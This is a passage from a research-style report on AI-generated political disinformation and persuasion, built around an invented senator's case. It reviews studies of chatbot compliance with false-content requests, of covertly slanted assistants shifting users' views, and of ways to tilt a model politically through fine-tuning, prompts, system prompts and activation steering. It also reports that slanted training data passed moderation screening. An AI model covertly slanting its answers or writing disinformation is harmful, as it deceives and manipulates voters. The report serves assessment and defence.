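| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25 | 30.5 |
| Huihui AI, safeguards removed | 80 | 74.5 |

For misinformation, two models with safeguards did nearly as badly as the one without, while for other harmful content the gap between them was very large. The comparison is loose because the underlying models differ, but it suggests that several developers had worked much harder to block dangerous material than political falsehoods. The scores are a poor measure of quality, since a clumsy false paragraph and a polished one both count as a success. The table also includes no harmless requests, so Claude's low score could reflect good judgement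 or a general reluctance to answer. Enkrypt AI, which contributed to the work, sells AI security testing and has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

Chatbots now answer nearly every question about the news, but their resistance to someone deliberately seeking falsehoods depends heavily on the developer. Neither quality nor price is much of an obstacle anymore. Williams and colleagues estimated that 300 articles, a month's supply, would cost about $4,500 from a Chinese content firm and 30 cents with Gemini. At Lohn and Musser's 2021 rate for GPT-3, the same articles would have cost roughly $150 to $230. Researchers have since turned from generic false stories to text written for a particular audience, as Wei and colleagues describe, and to comments and simulated personas. A test using only news articles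 would miss much of this.

### Designing a test for Senator Vale's case

To test whether a chatbot would help the volunteer, an assessor should use claims that are false beyond dispute, which are harder to find than one might expect. Vykopal and colleagues used the narrative that people die after being vaccinated against COVID-19. As worded, this is true, because some people die after any vaccination, mostly of unrelated causes, so a model could support it without writing a false sentence. "Senator Vale pleaded guilty to bribery last March" is a better test claim, since court records would show whether it is true.

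The assessor should pair each request for false content with a harmless request of the same length and style, such as one for a story about the funding Vale won for the clinic. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3 fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets and 80 of 102 for false ones. Without the result for accurate tweets, nobody could tell how many of the 22 failures were related to the falsehood. The assessor should also repeat the requests with other senators' names, because a model that refuses to write disinformation about Vale may still write it about her opponent.

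Some requests that belong to a disinformation campaign are innocent on their own. DisElect is designed so that 200 of its 2,200 "malicious" prompts ask only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town. A novelist might want the same thing, so a high compliance rate on these prompts is no reason for alarm. Williams and colleagues don't argue that a model should refuse all their prompts, and they suggest that a provider can recognise misuse better from a pattern of requests than from a single request.

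Raters should judge the quality of each text without knowing its source, and the texts should include human-written ones on the same subject. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, the raters were team members who knew that a model had written every text, which could have biased their scores. If the volunteer's campaign might reach voters in another language, the assessor should repeat the test in that language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. They counted declined questions as failures, so these rates can't be compared with the 35% from August 2025, which covers only repeated falsehoods.

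The most useful result is the share of requests that produce a text the volunteer could post. If a chatbot refuses 40% of requests and raters find two-thirds of the rest usable, then 40% of all requests succeed. This is well above the roughly 27% at which the invented propaganda firm in the earlier cost calculation broke even. The volunteer can also try again. Claude-4-Sonnet scored 5.75%, and if each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of a dozen attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and each refusal gives the provider another chance to notice, but a low success rate per request still offers less protection than it seems to.

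An open-weight model's refusal rate is almost useless for predicting what a determined adversary could get from it, because the adversary can use a version without safeguards, like the one from Huihui AI. It is safer to assume that the model will comply with every request and to test only how well it writes.

A chatbot that repeats a falsehood by mistake calls for a different response from one that writes a false bribe story on request. The person who asked Meta AI about the Ukrainian soldiers wanted the truth, and better sources might have prevented its mistaken answer. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often among Claude's sources when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Better sources would not stop the volunteer, who already knows that the bribe never happened. An assessor can't tell from an overall rate of false answers which of these problems a chatbot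 has.

High marks for style are also easy to overinterpret. In an early study, people found false articles by the model Grover more trustworthy than false articles by human writers, but readers can trust an article's style without changing their vote. Researchers who had tested GPT-2's news stories similarly wrote in an article for the American Political Science Association (APSA) that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation". A rater might think a local reporter wrote the story about Vale and still not believe it. Testing whether the story would lose her votes requires comparing the opinions of people who read it with those of people who didn't.

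## Measuring the effect on readers and users

To find out whether the bribe story would turn voters against Senator Vale, a researcher could recruit 1,000 voters and toss a coin for each. Those who get heads read the story. The others, the control group, read something unrelated, such as an article about gardening. Everyone then says whether they think Vale took a bribe. Because only the coin decided who read what, the two groups should be alike in party, age and everything else, and a large difference in their answers must come from the story. Without the control group, the researcher couldn't tell how many readers already thought Vale was corrupt.

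### What a shift in opinion means

Suppose 30% of the control group agree that Vale took a bribe, and 42% of the story's readers do. The effect is 12 percentage points, so for every 100 people who read the story, 12 more believe it than would have otherwise. The same effect can be reported as a 40% increase, which sounds more alarming.

With 500 people in each group, chance alone could move the result by several points. The 95% confidence interval here, which is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is about 6 to 18 percentage points. Detecting small effects takes much larger experiments. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d requires about 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each group, where p is the share who agree and both p and d are fractions. If about half agree, 500 people per group are enough to detect a shift of 9 percentage points, but a shift of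 1 point takes 40,000. Also asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces these numbers, because their earlier answers predict much of their later ones.

In many experiments, participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and researchers compare the average ratings instead of counting how many people agree. An average can rise by 5 points because everyone moved slightly, or because one person in twenty jumped from 0 to 100. These two cases could affect very different numbers of votes, so it helps to distinguish "points" on a rating scale from "percentage points" of people. Some researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, to compare results from different scales.

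Asking people how persuasive they find a text is easier than measuring how much it changes their opinions, but much less useful. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model. They say the ratings rarely match how much readers' opinions change.

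### Articles by propagandists and by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write three articles on the topic of each original, then summarised each original's main claim in a sentence. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

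In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each said whether they agreed with four of the six claims without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two claims and gave their opinion of those.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
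| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved the prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three such articles on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. It covers the articles that proved most persuasive in the survey, and a propagandist relying on judgment alone would sometimes pick a less persuasive one. Some of the top articles will also have scored well partly because of who happened to read them.

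The increase from 24.4% to 43.5% is also hard to interpret. Few Americans probably had a firm opinion on whether Saudi Arabia was paying for the wall, and someone who has just read that it is may agree because they have no other information. Readers would be more resistant to a claim about a well-known senator. The comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists is more reliable, because both sets of articles were tested on the same readers with the same questions. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the real propaganda was an easy standard to meet, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. Still, GPT-3, a model from 2020, nearly met that standard without human help and met it with a little editing.

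### What changed when DCWeekly adopted AI

DCWeekly, a site run by a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after its operators started using AI. Until 20 September 2023, they copied articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators had failed to delete some of the model's notes. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light.

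The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

The site's subjects also changed. A program scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned guns, and did the same for crime. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers also report that the site's topics became more diverse, based on a rise from 0.29 to 0.45 in a score for how many topics each article mixes. That is only indirect evidence of a wider range across the site. The operators changed their sources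 at the same time, which alone could explain much of the shift. AI may still have made the new sources usable, since it could add a cynical tone to mainstream articles that lacked one.

To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten drawn at random from each period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims well above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. A test of twenty articles on one subject can't rule out a modest loss of quality, but any loss came with more than twice the output.

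### Conversations that try to persuade

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, which an article can't. The largest test of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven, or about nine minutes.

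In the British experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved readers' views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. The British experiments are stronger evidence because they were far larger and found the same advantage for conversation when they tested a second model.

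| Model | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version of March 2025 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, version of August 2024 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with persuasion training | about 9 |
| The same Llama model without it | about 6 |

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of only 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by about twice as much, although the researchers believe they are the same size and differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after the main run. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that adding a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade from several candidates, raised the small Llama model's effect by half, to roughly the level of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. This result matters most for a threat model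 because a model that small can run on a laptop, where no provider can monitor it.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Telling the models about a participant's opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle and colleagues' tailored messages had no clear advantage either. An assessor worried about Vale's constituents therefore needn't assume that an adversary has personal data on each of them.

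Packing the conversation with factual claims did make it more persuasive, but the researchers found a trade-off with accuracy. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

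The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it persuaded no better. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. A propagandist with enough true material could probably persuade people just as well without them.

About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

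#### Candidates, petitions and expert opponents

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Three rounds of messages raised support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among the candidate's opponents than among existing supporters. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs shifted opinions by 10 points or more, probably because fewer people had made up their minds about the measure than about the presidential candidates. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to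 be truthful.

Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is at most suggestive, because a 2-point move on a rating scale might not change anyone's vote. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and people can look away from an advertisement.

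Changing what people think may be separate from changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had newer models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on another website. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions didn't produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts, for example, was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. With only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, the studies could have missed a moderate link between opinion change and signing. But opinions changed mostly among people who had opposed the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who already supported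 it. If Vale's rival wants to get his own supporters to the polls, a survey that measures only opinions of Vale could miss the effect entirely.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 18,978 conversations and reports that AI was more persuasive than well-paid expert persuaders, including elite debaters.

### When nobody announces the slant

The supplier who tunes the news site's summariser to favour Vale's party would not tell readers it was trying to persuade them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested a hidden slant of this kind in a writing assistant. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without an assistant, and the others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side.

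The slanted suggestions changed both the views people expressed in their writing, according to 500 independent judges, and the views on social media they reported in a later survey. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. They made the slant strong to test whether an effect was possible, so the experiment is poor evidence about an ordinary assistant's mild slant. Writing an argument may also change the writer's mind in a way that reading a summary would not.

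In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the budget with the model, and revised it. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model gave 5 points more to education and took 6.6 from public safety. In the other task, participants' views on little-known political topics also tended to move towards the model's position, though not in every combination of topic and party.

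Slightly more than half of the participants with a biased model noticed the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing protected them. This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and people who notice a bias may differ in other ways from those who don't. The researchers also required everyone to discuss politics with the model, which users of an everyday chatbot seldom do, and measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

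*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built for the study and could talk to it about whatever they liked. They first used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

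Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden argument's effect is 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and the open conversation's is 21 points.

One reason for the gap is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% still hadn't seen a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, because even among people whose chatbot argued its side at least once, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and people with more such conversations were no more persuaded. A passing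 mention seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument. The hidden passages had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 for the chatbot's side of the open conversation.

In an earlier part of the experiment, Velez and colleagues had told participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which for some of them was secretly in favour of it. The slant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can evidently shift opinions when people are discussing the subject itself.

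The low exposure in the field experiment offers Vale little reassurance, because people who read the summariser's output have already opened a political story. The weak effect of brief mentions is more reassuring, since a three-sentence summary is also brief. But nobody in these experiments read a slanted news summary every morning for a year.

Users of the arguing chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less inclined to keep using it. A company that made the chatbot argue more forcefully would probably lose more users.

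### Paid participants and real audiences

The researchers paid nearly everyone who took part in these experiments. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or finished the survey in under three minutes. This is good survey practice, but a real voter may look at the bribe story for only two seconds before scrolling on. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their estimates varied widely, from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

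DCWeekly is the best evidence that such material can find an audience. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But sharing the story doesn't show that they were persuaded by it, and many may already have opposed aid to Ukraine. The survey of 880 adults doesn't measure the articles' effect on the site's own audience, because its participants came from outside that audience and were paid to read them. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine while it spread a dozen or so carefully invented stories like the one about the yachts.

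Follow-up surveys help test whether participants agreed with what they had just read only to be helpful or because it was fresh in their minds. In the experiments with GPT-4o and with the presidential candidates, between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained after a month, when little should have remained if these were the only reasons. Chen and colleagues found something similar after five weeks, although a third of their participants didn't return for the second survey. Some people therefore probably did change their minds. The surveys don't measure how many voters would start such a conversation without being paid, but the field experiment suggests that few would.

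### From a shift in opinion to votes

A shift per person becomes an estimate of votes only after an assessor multiplies it by the number of people it would reach and by the share of the effect that would last until election day:

votes moved = voters × share reached × shift × share that persists

The table applies this to an invented state with a million voters. In one column, Vale's rival advertises a chatbot that argues against her. In the other, someone has secretly slanted an assistant that many voters already use.

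| | Advertised chatbot | Slanted everyday assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters (invented) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share reached | 0.88%: measured by Chen and colleagues among people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a chat | 30%: invented share of voters who use this assistant |
| Shift in support | 13 percentage points: measured on an immigration policy, assumed to hold for Vale | 1 percentage point: measured by Velez and colleagues across all users, including those never exposed, and assumed to hold for Vale |
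| Share that persists | 38%: measured after five weeks, when 5 of the 13 points remained | 100%: assumed, because the slant continues until election day |
| Votes moved | About 440 | 3,000 |

The assistant has a much smaller effect on each person but moves far more votes, because people are exposed to its persuasion without having to seek it out. The vote estimate is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, or anything from 4,800 votes in Vale's favour to 11,100 against her.

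Both figures are probably too high because they assume that opinions about Vale move as easily as opinions about a policy. If the advertised chatbot had only the effect that Lin and colleagues found for presidential candidates, say 2.5 points with a third persisting, and each point translated into a percentage point of votes, it would move about 74 votes instead of 440. The effect for a senator less famous than those candidates might fall in between.

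The share of conversations about elections can be much smaller than the share of users who have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for a week in September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If someone has 100 conversations before an election and each has an independent 0.51% chance of being about it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be. The true share of users must be lower, because people interested in politics have a disproportionate number of these conversations. They also tend to have the firmest opinions. Requests for advice on how to vote were much rarer, at about 0.01%.

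Cost estimates are just as sensitive to assumptions. Chen and colleagues calculated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. The comparison assumes that advertisements have only 1% of their survey effect in the real world, the lowest of the 12 experts' guesses, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. Chatbot persuasion would also be hard to expand. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes.

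The least certain number in the formula is the easiest for the news site to replace, because the site can count from its own records how many people read each summary and how many of those summaries mention Vale.

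## How a model comes to favour a political viewpoint

A supplier who wants the news site's summariser to favour Senator Vale's party can change the model's weights, what the model reads, or how the computer runs it. An inspector who checks only one of these can easily miss the cause.

### Why slanted text produces slanted answers

Training raises the probability that the model gives to each word that actually came next in the text. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

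loss = −Σ log p(next word | the words before it)

The loss is a sum over every word in the text. A word the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.7, and a word it gave a 5% chance adds 3.0, so training changes the model most where the text differs most from what the model would have written.

In an invented example, a model continues "A higher minimum wage mostly" with "helps workers" 60% of the time and "costs jobs" 30% of the time. After fine-tuning on essays that always argue it costs jobs, the figures might be 25% and 65%, even if the essays contain no falsehoods. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, making one side's arguments more likely makes the other side's less likely.

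The shift spreads to other subjects because the same weights produce the model's answers on all of them. In the text that a model first learned from, people who argued for low taxes often also argued for long prison sentences. An adjustment that makes the first kind of argument more likely therefore tends to make the second more likely too. Graham and colleagues, who ran the economics experiment described earlier, suspect that fine-tuning makes a model write more like the kind of person who would have written the examples, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

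Part of the spread may come from simple associations between words. Graham and colleagues gave their models 160 choices between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. The original GPT-4.1 chose the option associated with "right", including clockwise and starboard, 47% of the time. A version fine-tuned on right-leaning economics did so 54% of the time, and one fine-tuned on left-leaning economics 42%. These choices have no political content, so word associations probably explain the difference.

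### Five routes and their traces

| Route | Who can use it | Main cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, or a customer of a company that sells fine-tuning | Collecting examples, plus a few hundred dollars or less of computing | Altered weights, and a training file if a company did the work |
| Example prompts | Anyone who can type into the model | A handful of examples | The text of the prompt |
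| Standing instructions | The operator, or an employee or supplier with access | A few minutes of writing | The system prompt and the record of changes to it |
| Changed activations | Anyone who runs the model on their own machines | Labelled text and some technical skill | Extra code beside the model, while the weights can stay the same |
| Seeding the web | Anyone who can publish many pages | Running the sites, with no control over the result | Public pages, and sometimes links in the model's answers |

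### Fine-tuning on chosen text

#### Extremist manifestos and GPT-2

One of the first tests came from the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. In an appendix to the 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues, Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. They had each model write about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world, and several dozen more without a prompt.

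The passages quickly took on the vocabulary of their sources. When a program sorted them into four topics by their wording, they formed clear clusters matching the ideologies, although the right-wing group didn't stand out under a second sorting method. The researchers acknowledged that they had measured ideology only indirectly. A text that attacks a doctrine uses much the same words as one that defends it. One passage from the white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its usual themes. The researchers traced this partly to a section of a manifesto that sets out its opponents' arguments to rebut them.

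Each model took 10 to 12 hours to train on a modest rented computer. The models kept the tone of a manifesto whatever the subject and were hard to convert to another ideology.

#### RightWingGPT

Three years later, the data scientist David Rozado used the same method to make a chatbot with mainstream conservative opinions. ChatGPT had just come out, and Rozado reported in *Danger in the Machine* (2023) that 14 of 15 political quizzes placed its answers left of centre. According to a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he chose views for the new model that were roughly opposite to ChatGPT's: social conservatism, support for free markets and a strong military, and acceptance of some loss of civil liberties for security.

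Rozado fine-tuned a close relative of ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers, some inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He then had another model rephrase the material to enlarge the set. In an earlier account, reproduced in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, Rozado gave the size of the enlarged set as 5,282 question-and-answer pairs. The computing for all the trials, training and tests cost less than $300, not counting the time he spent choosing and editing the answers.

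The finished model consistently gave right-of-centre answers on quizzes that Rozado hadn't used for training. But these quizzes resemble one another, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat subjects far from politics. People Rozado selected for a private demonstration agreed that the model leaned right, but its name revealed the slant, so they didn't have to detect it.

Existing partisan writing can replace much of the hand-picked material. According to *How Chatbots became Political*, Rozado later made left-wing and right-wing versions of a newer OpenAI model for about $2,000 in total, using sources such as The New Yorker for the left-wing version and National Review for the right-wing one. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes similar work with posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from political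 discussions on Reddit. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos have since built training material for a range of positions between the progressive left and the conservative right. Georgetown's fine-tuning of GPT-2 to imitate particular newspapers took half an hour. Together, these projects leave little doubt that a small organisation could give a model whatever broad leaning it wanted.

#### Economics lessons that changed views on crime

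RightWingGPT was trained on openly political answers, which a reviewer could have recognised, but the economics answers that Graham and colleagues used looked like ordinary professional material. Their data had a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 questions. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stressed how taxes on capital damage investment, and the left-leaning one stressed how concentrated wealth is. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

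GPT-4.1 then graded each version's answers on ten subjects outside economics, from 0 (most right-leaning) to 1 (most left-leaning). The original model averaged about 0.58.

| Measure | Right-leaning training | Balanced training | Left-leaning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Shift on criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Shift on cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
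| Shift on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Left-leaning option chosen in a forced choice (original model: 70%) | 42% | 59% | 86% |

The balanced version is the most useful control because it tests whether the slant of the answers mattered, or whether fine-tuning on any economics text would have moved the model equally far to the right. Balanced answers did move it slightly to the right, but only a quarter as far as right-leaning answers did. The neutral questions are a second control, and the model's answers to them barely changed.

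Graham and colleagues also had three other AI models regrade the answers. The right-leaning version's average shift ranged from −0.14 to −0.21 across the four judges, and the left-leaning version's from +0.15 to +0.24. The direction of each shift is therefore reliable, but these numbers do not show that one side's material works better than the other's.

The forced-choice test needed no judge because the model picked one of two answers to each of 159 questions. At first, the right-leaning answer was always listed first. When the researchers reversed the order, they found that the right-leaning version of the model strongly preferred whichever answer was listed first, and that the original order had exaggerated its shift. The table averages the two orders, which reduces the drop from 38 percentage points to 27, which is still large.

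Other training sets gave similar results. Sixty-two answers to practical business questions produced about three-quarters of the effect of the 200 economics answers. Fifty pieces of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual problems as structural ones, moved the model left about nine-tenths as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers that expressed a preference for country music and traditional songs, then gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties. The original model's answers matched the Greens most closely, while the fine-tuned model's matched the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

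When the researchers repeated the economics experiment on Gemma 3, a smaller open-weight model from Google, right-leaning answers moved it only slightly to the right on the graded subjects (−0.04). Balanced answers moved it slightly further (−0.06), so the slant of the text can't explain the rightward shift on that measure. The two versions did differ on the forced-choice test, and left-leaning answers moved Gemma clearly to the left on both tests.

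The other concerns extreme opinions. Graham and colleagues asked each version 85 leading questions about subjects such as race and antisemitism, and graded how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.28 after either right-leaning or balanced training. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training whatever the examples contain, which may explain much of this increase.

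The confidence intervals, such as −0.42 to −0.22 for criminal justice, account for variation from the choice of test questions, but not for any variation between repeated training runs.

#### What this means for screening training data

Companies that sell fine-tuning commonly screen customers' examples for hateful or dangerous content. Every training set in these experiments, including the economics answers, passed OpenAI's screening. When the researchers collected real questions and answers from think tanks' websites, they dropped only 4 of 263 items because of OpenAI's moderation classifier, and models they trained on the rest still moved in the expected directions.

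The slant comes from 200 answers that all weigh the evidence the same way, so a stricter filter for individual examples would not solve this. An economist may reasonably write that taxes on capital discourage investment, and a company that rejected that sentence would have to reject much of economics. A reviewer could look for the slant across the whole set, but would still have to decide whether the customer wanted it, as a free-market institute might.

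Testing the finished model is more promising. The provider or the news site can compare its answers with the original model's on subjects that the tuning examples never mention. The site should ask the supplier for both versions, because without the original it can't separate the effect of the supplier's tuning from any leaning the model already had. A shift doesn't prove bad intent, since tuning on balanced answers also caused one.

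Diluting the examples reduces the slant somewhat. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of everyday and programming questions, the left-leaning version's average shift halved to +0.10 and the right-leaning version's shrank to −0.02. A supplier who wants the slant has no reason to dilute the examples, so this mainly protects organisations that would otherwise tilt a model by accident.

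### A few examples in the prompt

Once models could learn a pattern from their prompt, a propagandist no longer had to train a model. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) repeated the Middlebury work on GPT-3. Without examples in the prompt, the model answered questions about QAnon fairly neutrally and said there was no evidence that the movement's anonymous leader was a military intelligence official. When given three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view, it answered yes to the same question and kept to the conspiracy theory on related subjects.

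This took seconds, whereas GPT-2 had needed hours, and a new prompt could switch the same model to another ideology. McGuffie and Newhouse took their published samples from the first or second attempt, so they weren't picking rare successes. But they didn't count how often the method worked or test the text on readers, so their experiment doesn't fully support their warning about large-scale radicalisation.

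Results from Graham and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt change a model less thoroughly than training does. They put five of the economics answers into the original GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. The right-leaning examples moved its answers to new economics questions by −0.21, close to the −0.26 from fine-tuning, but moved its answers on the ten other subjects by only about −0.01 on average. The left-leaning examples had a much larger effect on those other subjects, moving answers by about +0.15 on average.

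Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a cheap preview of what fine-tuning will do, but it would have misled a customer using the right-leaning set. On criminal justice, the prompted model moved slightly to the left, whereas the fine-tuned model moved far to the right, the largest shift in the experiment.

The slant lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. A volunteer using a hosted chatbot therefore has to include them each time, which leaves them in the company's records. Other users of the chatbot still get their usual answers.

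### Standing instructions and the case of Grok

Changing the system prompt needs no training data and takes effect immediately for every user, and the operator can undo it just as fast.

Grok's statements about South Africa, described earlier, are a public example. xAI called the change unauthorised, so the episode doesn't prove that the company's leadership chose the message. It made little difference to readers whether the order came from leadership or from one employee. A news site should therefore ask who can edit its summariser's instructions and whether a second person has to approve each edit.

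Users noticed Grok's political slant because its statements were conspicuous. An instruction to mention one party's failures slightly earlier in each summary would have been just as easy to write and much harder to notice.

Outsiders can now compare successive versions of Grok's system prompt. This is useful, but they must trust that the published text is the one in use, and it doesn't cover fine-tuning. Later in 2025, Grok reportedly posted antisemitic statements praising Hitler. Graham and colleagues cite the incident as a sign that control over models remains fragile. Nobody can tell from such posts alone whether the cause was the system prompt, the training or a user's provocation.

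Instructions may also change a model's manner more than its opinions. Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer as an economist who emphasises efficient markets. It adopted the academic tone, but its views on other subjects shifted less coherently than they did with five example answers. Their instruction described a profession and didn't mention politics, so the result is weak evidence about what an explicitly partisan instruction would do.

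### Changing a model's internal activations

While a model processes text, its parts pass one another numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every input. Researchers can shift the political viewpoint of a model's output by altering the activations as the model generates text.

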